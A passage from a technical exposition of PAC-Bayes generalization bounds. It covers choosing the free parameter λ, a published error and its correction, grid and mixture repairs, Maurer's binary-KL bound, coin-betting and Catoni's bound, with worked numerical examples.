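Letting λ depend on δ makes little difference to the limits. Leaving ln(1/δ) out of the formula for λ gives λ = 2,828, and the limits become 0.072 at δ = 0.05 and 0.076 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

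The subset construction does not contradict this bound. Suppose λ = 2,828, δ = 0.00009 and the prior is the algorithm's average output distribution. On a good sample, the KL term is nearly zero and the bound is 0.039, while the true gap is 0. On a bad sample, the KL term raises the bound to about 2.5. This is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1, but the true gap of 0.5 still satisfies it.

### All posteriors at once

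The bound holds for every posterior simultaneously outside a single set of samples with total probability at most δ. This is stronger than guaranteeing the bound for each posterior separately with probability 1 − δ, which would allow a different set of failing samples for each posterior. An analyst can therefore train 50 networks with different settings, form a posterior around each, and report the one with the best bound, without dividing δ by 50. The analyst must still choose the prior, λ and δ before seeing the data.

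The analyst can also choose the posterior that minimises the bound on the loss on new data. Only the training loss and KL(P‖Q)/λ depend on the posterior. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with h equal to −λ times the training loss, their sum is smallest for the Gibbs posterior, which weights each model in proportion to its prior probability times e^(−λ × training loss). With λ = 2,870, if two thresholds have equal prior probability, the one that misclassifies one percentage point more of the training patients gets a weight about three trillion times smaller.

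The bound holds for all posteriors at once, but its tightness depends on how well λ suits the posterior's KL term. With λ = 2,870 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.040 for a posterior with a KL term of 10 nats, while a λ chosen for 10 nats would give 0.025. Choosing λ after seeing the KL term needs an extra argument, because the proof fixes λ in step 1.

The bound also gives no guidance on which prior to use. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the same fixed-λ bound and observe that transforming the prior and the posterior by the same invertible map leaves it unchanged. For example, swapping thresholds A and C in both distributions leaves the KL term at 0.446 nats, so the limit on the gap stays the same. But if C classifies patients far worse than A, the training loss may be much higher. The KL term and the training loss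 can both be small only if the prior happened to favour models suited to the problem.

### One inequality for the average and for high probability

The average bound and the PAC-Bayes bound both follow from one exponential inequality. Averaging over the prior is the same as averaging over the posterior with each model weighted by Q/P, apart from models to which the posterior gives no weight, and leaving those out can only lower the result. The ratio Q/P is e raised to minus the information density, so step 2 implies

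E[exp(λ gap(W, S) − ln(P(W)/Q(W)) − λ²σ²/(2n))] ≤ 1,

where the expectation covers the sample and a model W drawn from the posterior.

Jensen's inequality says that e raised to an average is at most the average of e raised to the variable. Applying it to the sample and the model together moves both averages into the exponent and gives

E[gap] ≤ E[KL(P‖Q)]/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The average KL term is a constant, so here we can choose the λ that minimises the bound without adding an extra term. The bound becomes √(2σ² E[KL]/n). If the prior is the algorithm's average output distribution, this is the mutual information bound of Xu and Raginsky.

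For the PAC-Bayes bound, one applies Jensen's inequality only to the draw of the model. The information density becomes the KL term, and the sample remains random outside the exponent:

E_S[exp(λ E_P[gap] − KL(P‖Q) − λ²σ²/(2n))] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality then gives the fixed-λ bound. Applying it without Jensen's inequality gives a single-draw bound. At λ = 2,828, the average bound is 0.071, and the confidence term ln(1/δ)/λ adds 0.001 at δ = 0.05 or 0.005 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

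Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi (2023), in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality*, turn this pattern into a general notation. For a fixed η > 0, they call X stochastically exponentially smaller than Y if

E[exp(η(X − Y))] ≤ 1.

An exponential stochastic inequality (ESI, pronounced "easy") between X and Y states that E[exp(η(X − Y))] ≤ 1 for some η > 0. Jensen's inequality gives E[X] ≤ E[Y], and Markov's inequality gives X ≤ Y + ln(1/δ)/η with probability at least 1 − δ. In the PAC-Bayes case, X is the posterior-average gap, Y is KL(P‖Q)/λ + λσ²/(2n), and η is λ. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* states its main theorem as an ESI and derives both the expectation and high-probability bounds from it.

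The condition E[X] ≤ E[Y] alone does not imply an ESI between X and Y. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and Y = 0. Both means are zero, but the expectation of e^{ηX} is greater than 1 for every η > 0, so the ESI fails. That expectation is at most e^{η²/2}, so the ESI holds if Y = η/2 instead. The term λσ²/(2n) in the PAC-Bayes bound similarly allows for chance variation in the gap.

Grünwald and colleagues prove a partial converse. If X ≤ Y + ln(1/δ)/η holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, then X and Y satisfy an ESI with η/2 in place of η, after adding (2/η) ln 2 to Y. So any bound with this dependence on δ, whatever its proof, implies a bound on an exponential moment, with somewhat worse constants.

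The notation also leads to slightly tighter bounds when a proof links several inequalities. If X is below Y and Y is below Z, each with the same η, converting both to high-probability statements and using a union bound gives X ≤ Z + (2/η) ln(2/δ). Combining the exponential inequalities first and applying Markov's inequality once gives X ≤ Z + (2/η) ln(1/δ). For a chain of ten inequalities at δ = 0.05, combining first reduces the logarithm from 5.3 to 3.0.

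### Where the assumption about the loss enters

Tong Zhang's information exponential inequality of 2006, which Banerjee and Montúfar use to derive both kinds of bound, separates the change of measure from the assumption about the loss. It replaces the loss on new data by

M_β(w) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β ℓ(w, Z))],

often called the annealed expectation, where β = λ/n. For a fixed model, the expectation of exp(λ(M_β(w) − training loss)) is exactly 1, because the definition cancels the product over the n examples. Steps 2 to 5 then work for any real-valued loss and bound the posterior average of M_β by the training loss plus (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ.

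We need the sub-Gaussian condition only to convert the bound on M_β into a bound on the ordinary loss, which exceeds M_β by at most βσ²/2. In the running example, with λ = 2,870, this maximum is 0.036. The true difference is almost exactly that for a model that misclassifies half of all new patients, but only 0.006 for one that misclassifies 5%. The fixed-λ bound is therefore about 0.03 looser than necessary for an accurate classifier.

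### From McAllester to the exponential moment

The first bounds of this family predate the KL term. In 1997, Shawe-Taylor and Williamson assigned a preference to each of a growing sequence of model classes and added a penalty for models from less preferred classes. In 1998, David McAllester proved a bound for a countable list of models by combining Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound. The union bound gave each model w a share of δ proportional to its prior probability Q(w), which introduced a ln(1/Q(w)) term into the bound for w. A year later he replaced the single chosen model with a posterior, and the KL divergence replaced ln(1/Q(w)). The two are equal when the posterior puts all its probability on w. Hellström and colleagues trace the use of exponential inequalities to derive different kinds of bound back at least to Zhang in 2006 and Catoni in 2007.

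McAllester's later theorem has no λ. For losses between 0 and 1, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a slightly sharper form, in which the limit is √((KL + ln(ξ/δ))/(2n)) and ξ is of order √n. At n = 10,000, ln ξ adds about 5 nats to the KL term, which raises the limit in the running example from 0.072 to just under 0.074.

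## Choose the free parameter without breaking the guarantee

The λ that minimises the fixed-λ bound depends on the KL term, and so on the sample, but the proof allows λ to depend only on quantities known beforehand, such as n, σ and δ. Substituting the best λ anyway gives a formula without λ,

√(2σ²(KL + ln(1/δ))/n),

which is 0.072 in the running example. The five-step proof does not establish this formula.

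For each λ, the bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, and this set can differ between values of λ. Suppose 20 values of λ each fail on a different 5% of samples. Each bound is valid at δ = 0.05, but on every sample, one of them fails. An analyst who reports the smallest of the 20 limits runs a high risk of reporting one that fails, because a bound fails exactly when its limit is too small.

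### A published error

Hellström and Durisi made this mistake in 2020. They derive the average bound from the inequality

λ²σ²/(2n) − λE[gap] + I(W;S) ≥ 0,

which holds for every real λ. A quadratic that is never negative cannot have a positive discriminant, so E[gap]² ≤ 2σ²I(W;S)/n. This is correct, because the expected gap and the mutual information are constants.

For the PAC-Bayes bound they reach a similar inequality,

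λ²σ²/(2n) − λE_P[gap] + KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) ≥ 0,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each fixed λ. They then apply the discriminant argument again. That argument needs the inequality to hold at every λ on the same sample, whereas the proof supplies it at one λ only.

The resulting formula, stated for the absolute value of the gap, can be false. Suppose a model fixed in advance misclassifies half of all patients, and we test it on three. The KL term is zero, and at δ = 0.24 the formula limits the absolute gap to 0.488. But with probability 1/4 the model is right on all three patients or wrong on all three, and the absolute gap is then 0.5. The bound with a positive λ fails in one of these cases, and the bound with a negative λ fails in the other. Each failure has probability 1/8, which is within the allowed 0.24, but their combined probability exceeds it.

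Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) fixes this example, because the KL term is the same on every sample and the best λ is known up to its sign. When the KL term varies, the best λ may take many different values across samples, and a factor of two is no longer enough.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, report the same slip in a 2021 paper by Guedj and Pujol, and credit Banerjee and Montúfar with pointing it out. Hellström and Durisi published a correction in 2021, *Corrections to “Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density”*, which replaces the formula with

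|E_P[gap]| ≤ √(2σ²(KL(P‖Q) + ln(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

The correction also changes Hellström and Durisi's single-draw bound in the same way, with the information density in place of the KL term. They link to the correction from the paper's web page, but some copies still contain the original formula, so it is safer to take the bound from the correction.

The bounds in the 2020 paper that replace the KL term with a constant, such as one based on its moments, remain valid because the best λ is then also a constant. The correction's sketch of this argument splits δ between two events. Bounding the absolute value of the gap involves three events, one for each sign of λ and one for the KL term, so a careful derivation uses δ/3 where the sketch uses δ/2.

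### Fix λ from a guess

The simplest repair is to tune λ to a guess of the KL term, as in the running example. The guess may come from experience or from a pilot run on separate data. If the best λ is r times the λ actually used, the bound still holds, but the limit is larger than the best one by a factor of

½(r + 1/r).

Suppose the analyst tunes λ for 100 nats and the KL term turns out to be 400. The limit is then

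(400 + 3.0)/2,870 + 2,870 × ¼/20,000 = 0.176,

while the best λ would have given 0.142. Because λ depends on the square root of the KL term, even this fourfold error adds only 24%. A twofold error adds about 6%.

Default values that ignore the KL term can do much worse. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) illustrates the fixed-λ bound with λ = √n, which for a loss between 0 and 1 gives

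(KL + ln(1/δ) + 1/8)/√n.

This bound tends to zero as n grows if the KL term stays fixed. In the running example, though, λ = 100 is 29 times too small and gives a bound of 1.03. Setting λ = n gives 0.135, but 0.125 of that remains however large the sample becomes.

### Take a union bound over a grid

An analyst who cannot guess the KL term can fix m values of λ before seeing the sample. A union bound over these values adds ln m to the KL term, as with the finite list of models in the previous section. All m bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst can pick the smallest one after seeing the sample.

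In the running example, the best λ is about 490 when the KL term is zero, and the limit reaches 1 when the best λ is 40,000, so a grid needs to cover only this range. Starting at 500 and doubling takes seven values, which adds 1.9 nats. The limit is then 0.076 for a KL term of 100 nats and 0.151 for 400. Raising λ by 10% at each step instead takes 47 values and adds 3.9 nats, but the limits fall to 0.073 and 0.143. The finer grid is better because the added nats grow only with the logarithm of the number of values, while a coarse grid may have no value close to the best λ.

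Grids of this kind go back to Langford and Caruana in 2001 and Catoni in 2003. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe them as using powers of e between 1 and n. The union bound then adds a term of ln(1 + ln n), which is 2.3 nats at n = 10,000, and the final formula also contains a multiplicative constant of e. Most of that constant comes from eliminating the grid from the formula. Evaluating the bound at each grid value and taking the smallest limit gives a result at most 13% above the limit at the best λ, provided the grid covers that λ. For a related bound, Hellström and colleagues mention Catoni's grid of powers of two and McAllester's heuristic list of candidates.

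*More PAC-Bayes bounds* applies the grid to the KL term instead of λ. It divides the range from 0 to n into n intervals of length 1 and assigns each interval the λ that suits its upper end, with failure probability δ/n. Rounding the KL term up costs at most 1 nat and the union bound costs ln n. For sub-Gaussian losses the limit becomes

√(2σ²(KL + ln(en/δ))/n),

which is 0.075 in the running example. The theorem makes no useful claim when the KL term exceeds n.

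This method gives a looser bound here than the 47-value grid, but it needs no explicit formula for the best λ, so it extends to losses with heavier tails, for which there may be no such formula. The general theorem requires only a known bound on the loss's exponential moments over some range of λ.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give a version without the cap at n. Interval k gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k², so the shares have a finite sum even over infinitely many intervals. This adds 1.5 + 2 ln(KL + 1) nats, which doesn't depend on n. For a KL term of 100 nats, the addition is 10.7 nats and the limit is again 0.075. A simpler form multiplies the KL term by 1.1 and adds a constant of about 5.6 nats, giving a limit of 0.077.

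Intervals that grow geometrically reduce the term added by the union bound to ln(2 + ln n), but the resulting formula multiplies the KL term by e. When the KL divergence is 100 nats, this increase outweighs the reduction, and the limit rises to 0.118.

### Bound the exponential moment of the squared gap

The 2021 correction avoids choosing λ by working with the squared gap. The derivation starts with one fixed model w and its gap X. Step 1 of the five-step proof, which works for negative λ too, gives

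E[e^{λX}] ≤ e^{λ²σ²/(2n)} for every real λ.

To pass from X to X², introduce a standard normal variable G, independent of the sample. For any number a, the average of e^{aG} over G is e^{a²/2}. Choose t between 0 and 1 and let a = X√(tn)/σ. Then

exp(tnX²/(2σ²)) = E_G[exp(G·X√(tn)/σ)].

For each value of G, the expectation of the right-hand side over the sample is an exponential moment of X with λ = G√(tn)/σ. The sub-Gaussian condition limits it to exp(tG²/2). Averaging this over G gives a Gaussian integral equal to 1/√(1 − t), so

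E_S[exp(tn·gap(w, S)²/(2σ²))] ≤ 1/√(1 − t).

The right-hand side is infinite at t = 1. The correction takes this inequality from a textbook by Wainwright and sets t = 1 − 1/n, which gives

E_S[exp((n − 1)·gap(w, S)²/(2σ²))] ≤ √n.

The rest of the proof follows the pattern of the previous section:

1. Average over the prior and exchange the two expectations. The moment is still at most √n.

2. Apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, E_Q[exp((n − 1)·gap²/(2σ²))] ≤ √n/δ.

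3. Change measure with h = (n − 1)·gap²/(2σ²). On the same samples, every posterior P satisfies (n − 1)·E_P[gap²]/(2σ²) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(√n/δ).

4. Apply Jensen's inequality in the form (E_P[gap])² ≤ E_P[gap²], and solve for the gap.

The result is the corrected bound. In the running example, ln √n is 4.6 nats and the limit is

√(½ × (100 + 3.0 + 4.6)/9,999) = 0.073.

For a KL term of 400 nats, the bound is 0.143, and it requires no guess in advance. It also covers both directions of the gap without an extra ln 2, because squaring the gap removes its sign.

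The variable G serves the same purpose as a grid of λ values. Each value of G corresponds to a value of λ, and the proof averages over all of them before the sample is drawn. Probabilists call this the method of mixtures. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the method needs an exponential inequality of a particular quadratic form, which holds for sub-Gaussian losses but may not hold for others.

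The choice t = 1 − 1/n is convenient, but any t fixed in advance gives a valid bound:

|E_P[gap]| ≤ √((2σ²/(tn)) · (KL + ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(1/(1 − t)))).

With t = 0.99, the added term is 2.3 nats for every sample size, and dividing by t increases the total by about 1%. In the running example, the limit is still 0.073. For a trillion examples and the same KL term, the expression that multiplies 2σ²/n is 106 nats with t = 0.99 and 117 nats with t = 1 − 1/n. A sub-Gaussian bound therefore doesn't need the log √n term if the KL term is multiplied by a constant slightly above 1.

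### How much of log √n is necessary?

The harder question is whether the extra term can disappear while the KL term keeps a coefficient of exactly 1. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first appeared in 2004, studied this for losses between 0 and 1. Maurer measured the gap by the binary KL between training loss and loss on new data, which gives sharper bounds when the training loss is small. The corresponding exponential moment,

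E_S[exp(n · binary KL)],

is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. This halved the logarithmic term in earlier bounds, from ln(2n) to ln(2√n). At n = 10,000, an earlier bound with a failure probability of 1/100 becomes a bound of the same size with a failure probability below 1/10,000.

Maurer also showed that the moment is at least √n when the loss is either 0 or 1 and the model is neither always right nor always wrong, so no sharper estimate of this moment can remove the logarithm. Maurer then constructed posteriors for which the change of measure and Jensen's inequality are nearly tight, which leaves Markov's inequality as the loosest step. Removing the √n, if possible at all, "would have to follow a completely different path".

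Maurer noted that other bounds reduce the logarithmic term to ln ln n, or remove it, by multiplying the KL term by a constant above 1. If the KL term grows faster than ln n, as Maurer expects in most learning problems, that constant eventually loosens the bound more than the logarithm would. The same trade-off applies when choosing between t = 0.99 and t = 1 − 1/n. With a KL term of 400 nats and n = 10,000, t = 0.99 already gives a slightly looser bound.

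Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked what any proof of the standard kind could achieve. Such a proof chooses a convex function to compare training loss with loss on new data, changes measure and applies Markov's inequality. The squared difference and the binary KL are two possible comparison functions. Foong and colleagues consider the formula

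binary KL(training loss, loss on new data) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/n,

which is Maurer's bound without the logarithmic term. They proved that no comparison function chosen before the sample gives a smaller limit on average than this formula does. The formula is thus a floor for the whole method, but they did not prove that it is itself a valid bound. They call it the conjectured bound, and trace the question of its validity to an open problem posed by Langford in 2002.

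The proof first shows that, for a fixed sample, the best comparison function belongs to a family due to Catoni, which has a free parameter similar to λ. Optimising that parameter for the sample gives exactly the conjectured formula. Foong and colleagues call this optimisation "illegal" without a union bound, for the same reason that the 2020 proof was invalid. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* shows, however, that Catoni's bound holds for all values of its parameter at once with an added term between ln √n and ln(2 + √(2n)).

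The numerical evidence tends to support the conjecture. Foong and colleagues used a small convex neural network as the comparison function and trained it to minimise the average limit for samples of 30 examples. In two artificial settings with random training losses and KL terms, the resulting average came close to the floor. They left open whether some function always reaches it. If one does, the conjectured bound is valid, and the formula from 2020 also holds as an upper limit on the gap for losses between 0 and 1. The three-patient example shows that the formula fails for the absolute value of the gap.

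The answer makes little difference for large samples. At n = 10,000, the formula without the logarithm gives 0.072 and the squared-gap bound gives 0.073, but with 30 examples, a KL term of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, they give 0.23 and 0.29. According to Foong and colleagues, if a valid bound is already close to the floor, another comparison function cannot improve the average limit by much.

For average bounds, *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) identifies the best comparison function, which is the binary KL when the loss is bounded. It leaves open which function is best for high-probability bounds.

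### Coin-betting bounds

In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023) instead used a betting argument for losses between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each example's loss will be above or below the model's true mean loss μ. Betting a fraction b of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + b(loss − μ), where a negative b is a bet that the loss will be below the mean. The game is fair, so expected wealth stays at 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability that the gambler ends with more than 1/δ units is at most δ.

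The most profitable fixed b depends on the sample, as the best λ does. However, there is a betting strategy that uses only past examples and always ends with at least about 1/√(πn) of the wealth that the best fixed b would have produced. Combining this guarantee with a change of measure gives, for all posteriors with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[max over b of Σᵢ ln(1 + b(ℓ(w, Zᵢ) − μ_w))] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) + ln √(πn),

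where μ_w is the loss of model w on new data. The last term is a close approximation to the exact expression. The analyst finds the largest average of μ_w that satisfies the inequality, which is a convex optimisation problem. The bound also holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

At n = 10,000 the logarithmic term is 5.2 nats, almost the same as Maurer's 5.3. The improvement comes from the betting expression on the left-hand side, which uses the individual losses and is never smaller than n times the binary KL. The two are equal when every loss is 0 or 1. When losses take intermediate values and vary little, the betting expression can be much larger, which gives a tighter bound on μ_w.

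Jang and colleagues compared the bound with four earlier ones on small synthetic problems of 2 to 32,768 examples, and it consistently gave narrower intervals. However, the best posterior has no closed form, unlike the Gibbs posterior for the fixed-λ bound. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) continues this approach, replacing the KL term with a different divergence, but logarithmic terms in n remain.

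### Prices and conditions

The table shows how many nats each repair adds to KL + ln(1/δ), and its limit at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The coin-betting limits are upper estimates that use only the binary KL, so the full bound may be smaller.

| Repair | Added cost | Limit at 100 nats | Limit at 400 nats | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ tuned for 100 nats | none, but a wrong guess loosens the bound | 0.072 | 0.176 | a guess made without the sample |
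| Grid of 47 values of λ | ln 47 = 3.9 | 0.073 | 0.143 | range and spacing fixed in advance |
| Intervals of the KL term up to n | 1 + ln n = 10.2 | 0.075 | 0.144 | KL term at most n; extends beyond sub-Gaussian losses |
| Intervals without a cap | 1.5 + 2 ln(KL + 1) | 0.075 | 0.144 | as above, for any finite KL term |
| Squared gap, t = 1 − 1/n | ln √n = 4.6 | 0.073 | 0.143 | sub-Gaussian loss; covers both directions |
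| Squared gap, t = 0.99 | 2.3, then divide the total by 0.99 | 0.073 | 0.143 | as above, with t fixed in advance |
| Coin betting | about ln √(πn) = 5.2 | at most 0.074 | at most 0.143 | loss between 0 and 1; numerical optimisation |

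## Use the binary KL when the training error is small

Most of the limits in the previous section do not depend on the training error. With 10,000 patients and a KL term of 100 nats, the limit on the gap is about 0.073 whether a classifier misclassifies 2% of its training patients or 40%. But the error rate varies less from sample to sample when errors are rare, so the more accurate classifier should get a smaller limit, and it does if we measure the gap with the binary KL.

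### Two divergences with similar names

For a training loss p and a loss on new data q, both between 0 and 1, the binary KL in nats is

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The binary KL is written in lower case to distinguish it from the KL term, KL(P‖Q). The KL term compares two distributions over models, while the binary KL compares two error rates and is usually a small fraction of a nat. In the bound below, n times the binary KL is at most the KL term plus a logarithm.

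The binary KL describes how likely a misleading sample is. If a model fixed in advance has a true error of q, the probability that it makes exactly k mistakes on n patients lies between e^(−n·kl(k/n‖q))/(n + 1) and e^(−n·kl(k/n‖q)) (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). For n = 10,000, a true error of 0.5 and a training error of 0.47, the exponent is −18. For a true error of 0.05 and a training error of 0.02, the difference is still 0.03, but the exponent is −121. Hoeffding's inequality uses the exponent −2n(p − q)², where p = k/n is the training error, and this is −18 in both cases.

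### The exponential moment for a fixed model

The standard route needs a bound on the expectation of exp(n·kl(p‖q)) for one fixed model. Start with a loss of 0 or 1, so that the number of mistakes k follows the binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of k mistakes by the exponential and summing over k gives

Σₖ C(n,k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · (k/(nq))ᵏ ((n − k)/(n(1 − q)))ⁿ⁻ᵏ = Σₖ C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

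where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k patients out of n. The unknown true error q cancels, so the moment is the same for every model that is neither always right nor always wrong. For n = 2, the three terms are 1, ½ and 1, and the moment is 2.5.

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n flips. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer obtained a sharper estimate from Stirling's formula for factorials. For k between 1 and n − 1, the term is at most e^(1/(12n))·√(n/(2πk(n − k))), and the sum of 1/√(k(n − k)) over those values of k is at most π. Adding 1 for each of the two end terms gives

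E_S[exp(n·kl(p‖q))] ≤ 2 + e^(1/(12n))·√(πn/2) ≤ 2√n for n ≥ 8.

Seldin reports that a direct calculation confirms the bound of 2√n for n from 1 to 7 too. At n = 10,000, the simple argument gives 10,001, the middle expression gives 127, and 2√n is 200. Their logarithms are 9.2, 4.8 and 5.3 nats.

The bound extends to any loss between 0 and 1 by convexity. We replace each patient's loss with a coin flip that equals 1 with probability equal to that loss. Given the losses, the expected average of the flips is the training loss. The function exp(n·kl(p‖q)) is convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the training loss is at most its expected value over the flips. When we also average over the random draw of patients, the flips are independent and equal 1 with probability q, which is the case we have already solved. The moment is therefore still at most 2√n.

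### The bound for a posterior

The standard route now applies with h equal to n·kl(training loss‖loss on new data) for each model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of h is at most KL(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ) for all posteriors at once. The binary KL is convex in its two arguments jointly, so moving the posterior average inside it can only lower the left-hand side. The result is

kl(E_P[training loss] ‖ E_P[loss on new data]) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

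The denominator is n. It is easy to write 2n by mistake because 2n appears after the relaxation described below. For a model fixed in advance that makes no training errors, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, a denominator of 2n would limit the true error to 0.00061. But a model with a true error of 0.00062 has probability 0.002 of making no mistakes on 10,000 patients, which is twice the permitted failure rate.

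The numerator must contain the full divergence between posterior and prior, or an upper bound on it. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) states the bound correctly, but then replaces the KL term with a divergence computed after grouping the possible examples into cells. Grouping outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. With a single cell the replacement is zero, so a network that had memorised its training data would get the same limit as a model fixed in advance. The preprint's certified error of about 9% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, therefore does not follow from Maurer's bound.

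### Solving for the error on new data

Write K for the right-hand side of the bound. In the running example,

K = (100 + ln(200/0.05))/10,000 = 108.3/10,000 = 0.01083.

The limit on the true error is the largest q for which kl(p‖q) ≤ K. No closed formula for it is known, but kl(p‖q) increases steadily as q rises above p, so repeated halving of an interval finds it. For a training error of 0.02:

| Trial value of q | kl(0.02‖q) | Compared with 0.01083 |
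|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0063 | too small |
| 0.05 | 0.0121 | too large |
| 0.045 | 0.0091 | too small |
| 0.0475 | 0.0106 | too small |
| 0.04875 | 0.0114 | too large |

Halving the interval further gives 0.0479, so the true error, averaged over the posterior, is at most about 4.8% with probability at least 0.95. The same search below the training error gives a lower limit of about 0.6%. Both limits follow from the same inequality, so there is no need to split δ between them.

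Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but weaker answer. As a function of p, the binary KL has second derivative 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, and both the function and its slope are zero at p = q. Hence kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², and

q ≤ p + √(K/2) = p + √((KL(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

For a training error of 0.02, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.094, almost twice the exact one. The inequality uses 4 for the second derivative, which is correct only at p = ½. Between 0.02 and 0.05 the second derivative falls from 51 to 21, so the inequality discards most of the divergence there.

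Other closed formulas do better when the error is small. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) compare several and add two of their own in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. The table gives the limits for K = 0.01083.

| Formula | Training error 0 | Training error 0.02 | Training error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.370 |
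| Pinsker: p + √(K/2) | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.374 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, 2013: p + 2K + √(2pK) | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.402 |
| Rivasplata and colleagues, 2019: p + K + √(2pK + K²) | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.392 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, first: the same with (1 − p)K in place of K | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.375 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, second: p + K + √(2pK) | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.391 |

All of these bounds relax the same inequality, so an analyst can take the smallest without a union bound. There is little reason to use any of them for a final certificate, because inverting the binary KL exactly takes a computer negligible time.

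Closed formulas have been popular for training because gradient descent needs a derivative. García-Pérez and colleagues obtain the derivative of the exact limit by differentiating the equation kl(p‖q) = K:

dq = [dK + (ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − ln(p/q)) dp] / [(1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q].

At p = 0.02 and q = 0.0479 this gives dq = 1.47 dp + 1.63 dK. One more nat in the KL term therefore raises the limit as much as misclassifying 1.1 more training patients would. Under Pinsker's formula, the equivalent is 3.4 patients, so an algorithm that minimises that formula would keep the posterior too close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the common practice of shrinking the KL term by a hand-tuned factor to mismatches like this.

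The binary KL can also give a loose bound. Seldin considers a loss that equals ½ for every patient. The training loss then equals the true loss, but replacing the losses with fair coin flips adds variation. For a model fixed in advance, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the binary KL gives an upper bound of 0.512 on the true loss. When the loss can only be 0, ½ or 1, Wu and colleagues write it as half the indicator of "at least ½" plus half the indicator of "equal to 1". Inverting the binary KL separately for each indicator, with δ/2 each, lowers the upper bound to 0.5002.

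### Why the rate is 1/n at zero training error

If the training error is zero, then kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), and the bound becomes q ≤ 1 − e^(−K) ≤ K. K is the sum of the KL term and a logarithm, divided by n, so if the KL term does not grow with n, the limit on q falls as 1/n up to that logarithm. Alquier notes a rate of 1/n for PAC-Bayes bounds in this noiseless case. In the running example, the limit is 0.011.

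For a positive training error, we can derive the last formula in the table. For positive a and b, a ln(a/b) ≥ a − b. Applying this to the second half of the binary KL gives

kl(p‖q) ≥ q − p − p ln(q/p).

For r ≥ 1, 1 + ln r ≤ √(2r − 1), because the two sides are equal at r = 1 and the right-hand side grows at least as fast. With r = q/p, this turns the previous inequality into kl(p‖q) ≥ q − √(2pq − p²), and solving for q gives

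q ≤ p + K + √(2pK).

K falls as 1/n, and √(2pK) falls as 1/√n. The second term is larger when the training error p exceeds K/2, which is 0.0054 here.

Suppose the sample grows from 10,000 to a million patients while the KL term stays at 100 nats. At zero training error, the limit on the gap falls from 0.0108 to 0.00011, a factor of 97. At a training error of 0.02, the exact limit falls from 0.028 to 0.0022, a factor of 13. Pinsker's limit falls by a factor of 10 in both cases. A small training error helps even when it is not zero, because the error multiplies K under the square root.

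### Catoni's bound

Catoni's bound, published in 2007, avoids the term ln(2√n) by using a comparison function that is linear in the training loss. Fix a number β > 0 before seeing the sample. For a model with true error q and a loss of 0 or 1,

E[e^(−βℓ)] = 1 − q + q e^(−β) = 1 − q(1 − e^(−β)).

The expectation of exp(−nβp) is the nth power of this number. Define

C_β(p, q) = −ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−β))) − βp.

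Then the expectation of exp(n·C_β(p, q)) is exactly 1, whereas the binary KL needed an allowance of 2√n. For other losses between 0 and 1, the convexity of e^(−βx) makes it at most 1. This is Zhang's cancellation from the derivation of the log(1/δ) bound, written out for coin flips. The standard route gives C_β ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/n, and solving for the true error yields

q ≤ [1 − exp(−βp − (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)),

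where p and q are now averages over the posterior.

For a training error of 0.02 in the running example, the best choice is β = 0.88, which gives a Catoni limit of 0.0470, compared with 0.0479 from Maurer's bound. But an analyst has to guess β before seeing the training error. If β is 0.88 and the training error turns out to be 0.1, Catoni's limit is 0.160 and Maurer's is 0.150. With no training errors, Catoni's limit is 0.018 and Maurer's is 0.011. The largest value of C_β(p, q) over all β is kl(p‖q), but choosing β from the sample is the same mistake as choosing λ from it.

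Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, Catoni's bound also implies

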